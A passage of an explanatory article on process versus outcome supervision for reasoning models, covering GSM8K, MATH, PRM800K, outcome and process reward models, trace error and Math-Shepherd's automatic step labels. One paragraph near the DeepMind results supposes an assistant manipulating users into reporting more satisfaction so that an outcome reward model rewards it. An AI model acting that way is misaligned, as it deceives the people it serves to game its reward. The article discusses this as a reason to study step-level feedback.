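# Process supervision and its use in training reasoning models

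## Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Process supervision trains AI systems by giving feedback on every step of a written solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Both methods apply to large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time, and researchers have studied them mostly on school and competition mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from OpenAI, made process supervision well known and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements on single steps.

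### The text before the answer

Feedback on steps requires a model to write out its steps. The reasoning a language model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with only its final answer, the model replied 27. When the sample answer also showed the working, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and replied 9.

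Wei and colleagues then tested why the extra text improved accuracy. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which allowed extra computation but added no content, accuracy stayed near the baseline. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. So the steps have to contain reasoning and come before the answer. The benefit also depended on scale. Models of that time with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than when they answered directly.

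A person can also read a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues call it a window into the model's behaviour, but add that nobody yet knows how to fully characterise the computation behind an answer. The text may or may not describe that computation accurately.

### Problems that a program can mark

Two datasets recur throughout this field. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. She has 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The written steps matter a great deal even on problems this simple. When Cobbe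 and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, its success rate fell to 5.2%, from 20.6% with written steps.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The researchers gave 20 of them to a handful of university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and later models scored far higher.

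Mathematics suited comparisons of the two kinds of feedback because a program can mark the final answer. Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so the program only has to compare two strings of digits. Each solution in MATH ends with its answer in a box, and the program compares the contents with the reference answer, ignoring stray spaces and treating forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. No person has to grade the answers, so outcome supervision costs almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues saw no comparably simple way to automate the judging of steps, so they relied on people.

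In a multi-step calculation, one mistake is usually enough to ruin everything after it. Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that go wrong quickly become unrecoverable. The location of an error is therefore well defined and worth knowing. Mathematics is a favorable case because it has both well-defined error locations and easy-to-check answers, but Lightman and colleagues did not expect such answers to remain available in more complex domains.

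### One problem, two solutions

A problem from the labelling interface in *Let's Verify Step by Step* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of feedback. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? In the left column below, the first five lines follow the model's solution in that interface, and the rest complete it. The right column is an invented solution with two mistakes.

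| Line | Sound solution | Faulty solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | Call the numerator x |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x − 7 |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 2(3x − 7) |
| 5 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x + 14 |
| 6 | −x = −14 | −x = 14 |
| 7 | x = 14 | x = 14 |

Line 5 of the faulty solution has the wrong sign. Correct algebra from there would give x = −14, which does not solve the problem because it makes the fraction 2/7. But line 7 drops a minus sign, which cancels the first error and gives the correct answer, 14. An answer check therefore passes both solutions, while a step check passes the sound one and fails the faulty one at line 5.

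Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions to GSM8K problems in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer, and found two that had done so by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues turned this into a standard measure called trace error, which is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They put it at 14% for the best earlier system on GSM8K. The models differ, so the two figures do not amount to a trend, but they show that a right answer is imperfect evidence of right reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on the problems, and Lightman and colleagues suspected that MATH makes the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning look worse than it is in other domains.

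### Writing, scoring and updating

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, provides useful terms for describing how either check affects a model in training. The model being trained is called the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is what the model writes next.

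Researchers can choose how much text counts as one action. Lambert explains that the entire response is usually treated as a single action with a single reward. Uesato and colleagues instead treat each reasoning step as an action, which makes it natural to give feedback on each step.

A rollout is a solution sampled from the policy, or a continuation sampled from an unfinished solution. Because sampling is random, the same policy can write the sound solution to the fraction problem on one attempt and the faulty one on the next.

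Training then repeats a short cycle. The policy writes several rollouts for each problem, some procedure scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. For a problem $x$ and a rollout $y$ with score $R(x,y)$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right],$$

that is, to find the policy $\pi$ whose rollouts score highest on average. (Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.) Nothing in the formula fixes where $R$ comes from, and the choice between outcome and process supervision is a choice about $R$.

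The simplest option is a verifiable reward, which is a score computed by a fixed check, such as 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check can be a set of tests. Suppose a batch of rollouts contains both solutions from the table and several failed attempts. Both solutions receive a 1, so the update makes both more likely, including the line 5x = 6x + 14 in the faulty one. A reward for each step could credit the first four lines of the faulty solution but not line 5.

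### Two kinds of reward model

Where no fixed check will do, developers train a second model to produce the score. This is a reward model. An outcome reward model, or ORM, trains on labels that record whether the final answer was right. A process reward model, or PRM, trains to score each step. The two have similar loss functions (the quantity that training makes as small as possible), and setting them side by side shows exactly where they part. In the versions that Lambert gives, the loss of an ORM on a solution of $T$ tokens is

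$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c\log p_t+(1-c)\log(1-p_t)\right],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the model's estimate, at token $t$, of the probability that the answer will turn out correct. For a PRM on a solution with $K$ labelled steps it is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and $p_i$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is.

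The label $c$ has no index because every token in the solution gets the same label, based on the final answer, whereas each $y_i$ labels a single step. In the faulty solution, $c = 1$ for every token, so training pushes the ORM to score the sign error as correct. The PRM's labels for that solution are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, with the 0 marking the step that contains the error.

The right labels for the steps after the 0 are not obvious, because line 6 of the faulty solution follows from line 5 even though line 5 is false. Lightman and colleagues supervise only up to the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues label whether the steps *so far* are correct, so every line after the first major mistake is also labeled incorrect. A PRM trained on their labels therefore estimates something slightly different from whether an isolated step is sound.

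An ORM of this type is easy to mistake for a PRM because it also outputs a number at every token. Lambert classifies models by the labels in the loss, so a model trained on labels for reasoning steps is a PRM. An ORM may still learn to judge steps, however. Uesato and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though they warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to exploit this possibility. Its reward model writes a verdict on each step and then one on the outcome, but only the outcome verdict earns a reward in training. The researchers then use the step verdicts as they are. If outcome labels can produce good step scores, there is less reason to pay people to label steps, though this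 doesn't weaken the case for using step scores.

The literature uses the word "verifier" loosely. Cobbe and colleagues used it for a trained model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and Uesato and colleagues treat it as another name for a reward model. Lambert writes of a "verification function", which may be just a program that compares answers. In the broad sense, a verifier is any program or model that judges whether a solution, or a step in one, is correct.

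### Why anyone would pay for step labels

Step labels take human time and answer checks take almost no effort, so the extra work needs a justification. Lightman and colleagues offer two. The first is credit assignment, which means working out which steps made a solution succeed or fail. On a hard problem most rollouts contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong conveys little. A solution to the fraction problem that is flawless until it miscopies the answer in line 7 gets the same zero as a page of nonsense, while step labels show how far the reasoning was good and where it went wrong. This should matter more as the reasoning gets longer, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes an ORM's judgement as a single coarse signal for a long chain of thought. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, makes the same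 contrast between a sparse signal at the end and denser feedback along the way. The second justification is that step labels encourage reasoning people can check. An annotator has to understand a step to approve it, so a model trained on such approval should, the argument goes, learn to reason in ways people can follow. Uesato and colleagues point to teaching, where a right answer with a muddled explanation may confuse a student, and to the longer-term hope of noticing when a system gets good results by deceptive means.

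### From scoring solutions to training reasoning models

Lightman and colleagues tested something narrower than these motives suggest. They kept the policy that wrote the solutions fixed and trained only the reward models, which they compared by how often each one picked a solution with the right answer from a large number of rollouts. They called training the policy with reinforcement learning a natural next step, but deliberately did not take it. OpenAI's post about the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nonetheless describes process supervision as directly training the model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. The method may well do that, but the experiment did not show it.

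Since then developers have built reasoning models, language models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first to succeed with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a verification function. The simplest such function checks the final answer, which is outcome supervision, yet OpenAI had earlier argued for feedback on steps. Which parts of the work on process supervision, if any, entered the training of reasoning models?

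## How people label reasoning steps and what PRM800K showed

OpenAI trained its early verifiers for mathematics on final answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to solve GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, by naive extrapolation, reaching 80% would have required 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. So they sampled many solutions from a model of ordinary size and trained a second model, the verifier, to choose among them.

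The researchers first fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes the solutions, for only two passes through the training problems, because longer training made its solutions too similar. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution by its final answer. The researchers trained the verifier, which would later be called an ORM, on those marks. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and they kept the one with the highest verifier score. This method is usually called best-of-N, here with N = 100.

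A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equate to a 30-fold increase in size. OpenAI reported in a post about the work that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the dataset, while the system scored 55% on the same problems.

The experiments also exposed weaknesses in a verifier trained only on final answers. On small training sets it brought no benefit, probably because it memorised the correct answers before it learned anything general about reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. The 6-billion-parameter system improved with more samples up to about 400 solutions per problem, then got worse. Best-of-N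 keeps the highest-scoring solution, and although a larger pool contains more correct solutions, it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier scores too highly.

### Marking the first mistake

Uesato and colleagues tested whether feedback on steps would do better, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and the same grade-school problems. They showed annotators a problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and a solution by the model, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it, so even a true statement could count.

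One such judgement was enough to label every step of a solution. The final dataset contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, or about six labels per judgement. To get the most from so few judgements, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions to each.

Good annotators were hard to find. To qualify, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, where three of the researchers had already agreed on the location of the mistakes. Of 91 candidates, 21 joined the pool. The researchers later discarded the work of four annotators, about a fifth of the labels, because these four disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the same problems the researchers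 used to identify the weak annotators. The researchers had also asked annotators to correct each wrong step, but gave up on this because the corrections tended to stay too close to the reference solution, even when the model had taken a different and valid approach.

Agreement was weaker on solutions with right answers, and trace error depends entirely on judgements of these solutions. Two raters gave the same verdict on whether such a solution was free of errors 87% of the time, but most of these solutions are sound, so raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.34, against 0.915 for locating the first mistake in the training data. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, while an error that doesn't change the answer can be subtle.

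### Similar answers, different reasoning

On the outcome-based side of the comparison, the model started from a prompt with five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions with right answers and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Zelikman and colleagues proposed this method, called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in 2022. The five examples are the only human reasoning used in the training.

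The process-based model learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process supervision because a written solution supplies a target for every step. The researchers could then train either kind of model further against a reward model. With an ORM, they fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring of 96 full solutions. With a PRM, they built each solution one step at a time, drawing 96 candidates for each step and continuing from the highest-scoring one.

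At test time, every model generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose an answer by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. When they used a reward model, they weighted each solution's vote by its score.

| How the policy learned | How it chose an answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt, then final-answer training | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
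| Imitation of written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From a prompt, then final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| From a prompt, then training against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then training against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
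| Imitation, then training against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, final-answer training (outcome supervision) and imitation were almost equally accurate. Outcome supervision needs only one to four tokens of human labelling per question, while imitation needs hundreds, but it produced much worse reasoning. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

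Uesato and colleagues summarize the difference as a best trace error of 12.4% with reinforcement learning directly on final answers, against 3.8% with their best process-based method, but their own results qualify both numbers. The 12.4% comes from a model that started from a prompt, and it already includes using an ORM to choose among solutions. When the model was first trained to imitate written solutions, the same final-answer training with ORM selection gave a trace error of only 3.7%. Imitation with PRM selection, which is process-based throughout and uses no reinforcement learning, gave 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.8%.

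Disagreement between raters makes these figures less certain still. Each figure averages two raters' verdicts on 200 solutions. Counting only errors that both raters saw lowers the 12.4% to 2.1%, while counting errors that either saw raises it to 22.8%. The 3.8% becomes 0.5% or 7.1% by the same methods, so the two ranges overlap. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the noise and rely on the general trend, which is fairly consistent across the table. In one of the five randomly chosen trace errors they printed, the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer, which they did not consider an error.

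### Why answer labels gave the lowest error rates

The study's best results, 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error, came from a policy trained against the ORM. The low trace error is surprising because the ORM never saw a step label. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM had in effect learned to judge steps. On held-out validation solutions, its scores agreed with 85% of the step labels and 77% of the final-answer labels.

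They suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare. The timing of errors probably contributes as well. Suppose a solution has three sound lines and then an error. The ORM's training label at line 1 is "incorrect" because of the later error. Nothing in line 1 reveals that error, so the most accurate estimate the ORM can learn stays fairly high while the lines are sound and drops when an error appears, much as step labels do. Timing can't fully explain the result, though, because the ORM also agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels on the last line, where the two differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning wrong.

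Selecting solutions with the ORM cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a verifier that checked only the answer could not have lowered it. This also suggests that the ORM was responding to the reasoning as well as the answer. Cobbe and colleagues had already shown an example of their verifier giving a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

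That policy had first imitated human-written solutions, however, so answer labels alone don't explain the record. A cleaner test is the policy that started from a prompt with only five worked examples of human reasoning and then trained against an ORM. Its trace error was 5.5%, less than half the 12.4% from final-answer training.

Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and trained it at a low learning rate. They were in effect comparing an ORM with the same ORM after a little extra training on steps, so the near tie between the two is weak evidence about what a large set of step labels could do.

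They also caution that mathematics makes outcome supervision look better than it might in other domains. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so an ORM can learn to recognize wrong steps by learning to predict whether answers are correct. In other domains, bad conduct may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction, and an ORM could learn to reward that conduct.

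### Collecting 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues gathered about eighty times as many step labels on the harder problems of MATH. Their generator was a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They started from the base model, before any training on human preferences, trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it to write one step per line.

Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The paper defines neutral in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. In the summary of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution. A step that also makes progress is positive, and any other step is negative. Under either definition, the neutral label let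 the researchers put off deciding how to count such steps.

One problem in PRM800K is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first line of the solution restates the problem, and the second proposes factoring both numbers. The labeller marked both lines as neutral. The labeller marked the next line as negative. It gives 200,000 as 2<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup>, which is actually 320,000. The labelling stopped there, although the solution had 16 lines. It took a little over four and a half minutes.

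The collection had two phases. In the first, labellers judged several alternative versions of each step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every version was bad, they could write their own. The process was slow and repetitive, and some solutions fell into long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total.

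In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues also began to select which solutions people labelled. A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so they looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, which their current best PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. After each of ten rounds, the researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it to pick the next batch. This is a form of active learning, in which researchers use the model's current weaknesses to choose which data people label next.

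The resulting dataset is unbalanced in its solutions but not in its steps. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions reached a correct answer, but in the second only 13.2% did. Even so, 74.1% of the second-phase labels marked a step as correct, because a convincing wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake.

Labelers stopped at the first mistake, which kept down the cost per solution and made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. If a solution is correct, step labels and an answer check both indicate that every step is right. If it is wrong, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Labels beyond that point would have given process supervision a larger advantage.

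In a talk that OpenAI hosted in July 2023, Hunter Lightman explained that the labellers were mostly doctoral students in mathematics and physics. They wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's that paid a little better. Before the second phase, each had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers included another 10 to 20 test problems in each round so they could remove people whose quality slipped. The labellers saw the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method.

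Labellers made 1,085,590 judgements on 101,599 solutions. The training data excluded quality-control labels and labels from tasks that labellers could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. These solutions covered about 12,000 problems because Lightman and colleagues added 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems to its 7,500 training problems. They tested on the remaining 500, a set that later developers adopted.

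### From step scores to a solution score

The PRM is a language model that predicts a token standing for the label after the last token of each step. It is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, although Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates were important for stable training. The trained PRM can score every step of a finished solution in one pass.

Choosing among solutions requires a single number for each. Lightman and colleagues count neutral as positive, so that $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ deserves either label, and multiply over the $K$ steps:

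$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i .$$

*Let's Verify Step by Step* defines $S$ as the probability that every step is correct and computes it by multiplying the step estimates $p_i$. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM learned only from steps whose earlier steps were all correct. Each $p_i$ therefore estimates the probability that step $i$ is correct given that the earlier ones are, and multiplying these conditional probabilities gives an estimate of the probability that all the steps are correct. Under DeepMind's scheme, which labels every step after a mistake as incorrect, the output at the last step would already estimate this probability.

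The product of the step scores is biased against long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 10-step solution gets 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82 and a 30-step solution gets 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.55. A 45-step solution gets about 0.40, which is lower than the 0.42 of a 10-step solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one very doubtful step at 0.5. Some penalty is reasonable, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But if the PRM gives 0.98 to plainly sound steps, the product lowers a solution's score merely for spelling out its work.

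Another option is to use the lowest step score as the solution's score, which gives the 45-step solution in the example 0.98 and the ten-step one 0.5. However, the minimum doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful, so a solution with five doubtful steps is rated no worse than a solution with one. The choice hardly mattered in practice. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral counted as positive and as negative, and the four results ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems in 500. The product with neutral counted as positive scored highest.

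### Picking one solution from 1,860

The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions for each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's top choice had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. In the OpenAI talk, Lightman put the ORM at 72.4% and majority voting at 69.6%, which would make the PRM's lead over the ORM 29 problems. He spoke loosely of 100 samples in describing these methods, so the figures may not all come from pools of the same size. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM led at every number of solutions per problem and that its lead widened as that number grew.

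The widening lead makes sense, because a larger pool is more likely to contain rare correct solutions that a good scorer can find. One test problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in about two of 1,860 attempts (0.1%), so majority voting had no realistic chance of choosing the right answer. The PRM's highest-rated solution used a long chain of trigonometric identities to reach the correct answer, −√3.

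The PRM also made mistakes, such as giving a high score to a faulty solution to another problem. In that problem, Alice and Bob each start with a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags match afterwards. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

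Lightman and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. The PRM beat the ORM in all five. On the easiest group, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while the PRM held steady. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline beyond 400 solutions.

These results compare two complete systems more than two kinds of label. The researchers trained the PRM on solutions they had selected for being convincing and wrong, and the ORM on 100 ordinary samples per problem. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and shared no solutions with PRM800K. An ORM trained on PRM800K alone would have seen few right answers, and adding PRM800K's solutions to the ordinary samples didn't help. Lightman and colleagues say that the two training sets are not directly comparable and that each was their best attempt at its method. They ran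 the whole procedure at GPT-4 scale only once because the labels were so expensive.

Solutions to MATH problems circulate online, so the models' training data may have included some of them. As a check, Lightman and colleagues tested the methods on questions from exams published after that data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

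| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The text of the paper gives the total as 224, but the rows add up to 234, and the averages also match 234.) The PRM came first on every exam, including two subjects outside pure mathematics. The samples are small, though, and the PRM's lead over majority voting in physics is about two questions. More surprisingly, the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the AMC contests.

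### The same solutions with different labels

To find out how much the labels themselves contributed, Lightman and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computing power. They took between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. Paying people to do this would have cost far too much, so the large PRM took their place:

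- For process supervision, the large PRM labelled each step up to the first one it judged wrong.
- For one version of outcome supervision, it gave the whole solution a single label, correct only if every step passed.
- For the other version, a program checked the final answer.

The researchers labeled a step incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They chose this low threshold because the model was slightly biased toward positive labels.

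The small reward models then each picked from 500 solutions per problem. The process-supervised model did best at every training set size. Of the two outcome-supervised models, the one trained on the large PRM's verdicts did noticeably better than the one trained on answer checks, because the verdicts remove many solutions that reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. These false positives therefore account for part of the ORM's deficit. The rest is the gap between the two models trained on the large PRM's judgements, of which only the process-supervised one had labels showing where the error was. Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to easier credit assignment. In the OpenAI talk, Lightman said it could "maybe" disappear with a lot more data, since an ORM trained on enough wrong solutions might learn where they fail.

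It is debatable which version of outcome supervision is the fairer comparison. Lightman and colleagues prefer labels from the large PRM because they think MATH overstates the general importance of false positives, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. Few developers would use this form of outcome supervision, because something has to inspect every step to produce the label. The cleaner labels favour the ORM, but it still performed worse than the PRM.

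A more serious objection is that a PRM supplied the labels in a test of PRMs. The small PRM learned from judgements of exactly the form it would have to produce, and they all came from one model, which labels more uniformly than a group of people. Human step labels might have helped it less. The test was still not circular, because the researchers scored every reward model against the dataset's final answers, so copying the large PRM's errors would have made the small one less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns more from labels of a given quality when they locate the error. It doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain given the noise in human labels.

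The small models also allowed a test of active learning. Lightman and colleagues trained a simple reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They then built training sets from the solutions it rated most convincing, with 80% chosen from those with wrong answers and 20% from the rest. By comparing the slopes of lines fitted to accuracy with and without this selection, they estimated that it made labeling 2.6 times as efficient, though the result for the largest selected set fell somewhat below its line. When they retrained the selecting model between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose and brought no gain. PRM800K was collected with such retraining, so the estimate supports selecting convincing wrong solutions but not the full procedure used to build the dataset.

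### Why the two studies seemed to disagree

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found nearly equal final-answer error under both kinds of feedback, while Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. The OpenAI team attributed the difference mainly to the amount of supervision. In its small-scale experiments, a little process supervision gave similar accuracy to a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision gave higher accuracy when both had equal amounts of data. The DeepMind team had used far less process supervision than outcome supervision. It had step labels on 1,560 solutions for the PRM, while its ORM trained on 96 samples per problem, or nearly 700,000 solutions if the team used the whole training set.

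This explanation fits the numbers but remains a conjecture. OpenAI's study also used a more capable model and harder problems, and Lightman and colleagues did not test more labels on GSM8K to separate the effects of the three changes. Their small models also showed the benefit, which suggests that it does not require a model as large as GPT-4.

The two studies also measured different things. Uesato and colleagues had people read the solutions, and the largest differences they found were in trace error. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone. They found that step labels help a reward model find right answers, and they call this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they consider safer also performed better. They did not measure how often the solutions the PRM chose contained a wrong step. They also did not use the PRM to train the generator, and in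 the OpenAI talk Lightman said that using the labels to train models to write better solutions was an open question.

He also acknowledged that the cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number, and that harder mathematics needs labelers who are harder to find. Judging a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, for example, takes someone who can follow it. He thought that models might supply some of the labels, but said the evidence so far was inconclusive, because a base model would often approve obviously wrong mathematics when asked to check it.

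## Labelling steps without people

The answer key used in outcome supervision can also be used to label steps, without anyone reading the solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project of Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions, cut each solution after a step and had a language model finish it several times. It labelled the step good if at least one of the endings reached the known answer, and bad if none did.

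### Eight endings for every step

The model that writes the endings is called the completer. It receives the problem and the first $i$ steps of a solution, and writes $N$ continuations that end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. A program compares each with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label for step $i$ is the fraction that match:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

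The hard label records only whether any of them match:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The procedure then cuts the solution one step later and repeats. Suppose a solution has three steps and the completer writes eight continuations from each.

| Cut after | Continuations that reach the answer | Soft label | Hard label |
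|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 lowered the completer's success rate from 75% to 25%, yet it has the same hard label as step 1. The label could be right, since a valid but awkward step makes the rest of a problem harder. Or step 2 could be a mistake that two continuations happened to undo. In the fraction problem discussed earlier, a dropped minus sign cancelled the error in the line 5x = 6x + 14. If just one of eight continuations reaches the right answer through such an accident, the false line gets a hard label of 1.

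The soft label preserves the fall from six successes to two, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. It is also a rough measurement, because a step with a true success rate of 50% will yield two or fewer successes out of eight about one time in seven.

To build their dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two small models, removed duplicates and ran a 7-billion-parameter completer eight times from every step. This gave them about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as a choice between two tokens.

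They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More continuations made these labels less accurate, which the researchers attributed to false positives. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer by luck, at least one of four will reach it 19% of the time, and at least one of eight 34%. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, but a verifier trained on soft labels did about as well as one trained on hard labels.

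The 86% agreement is probably higher than it would be on harder or unseen problems, since GSM8K problems are easy and the completer had seen the questions in training. When the researchers removed the questions behind the 160 steps from a completer's training data, its labels matched the human ones markedly less well.

### Better selection and better training

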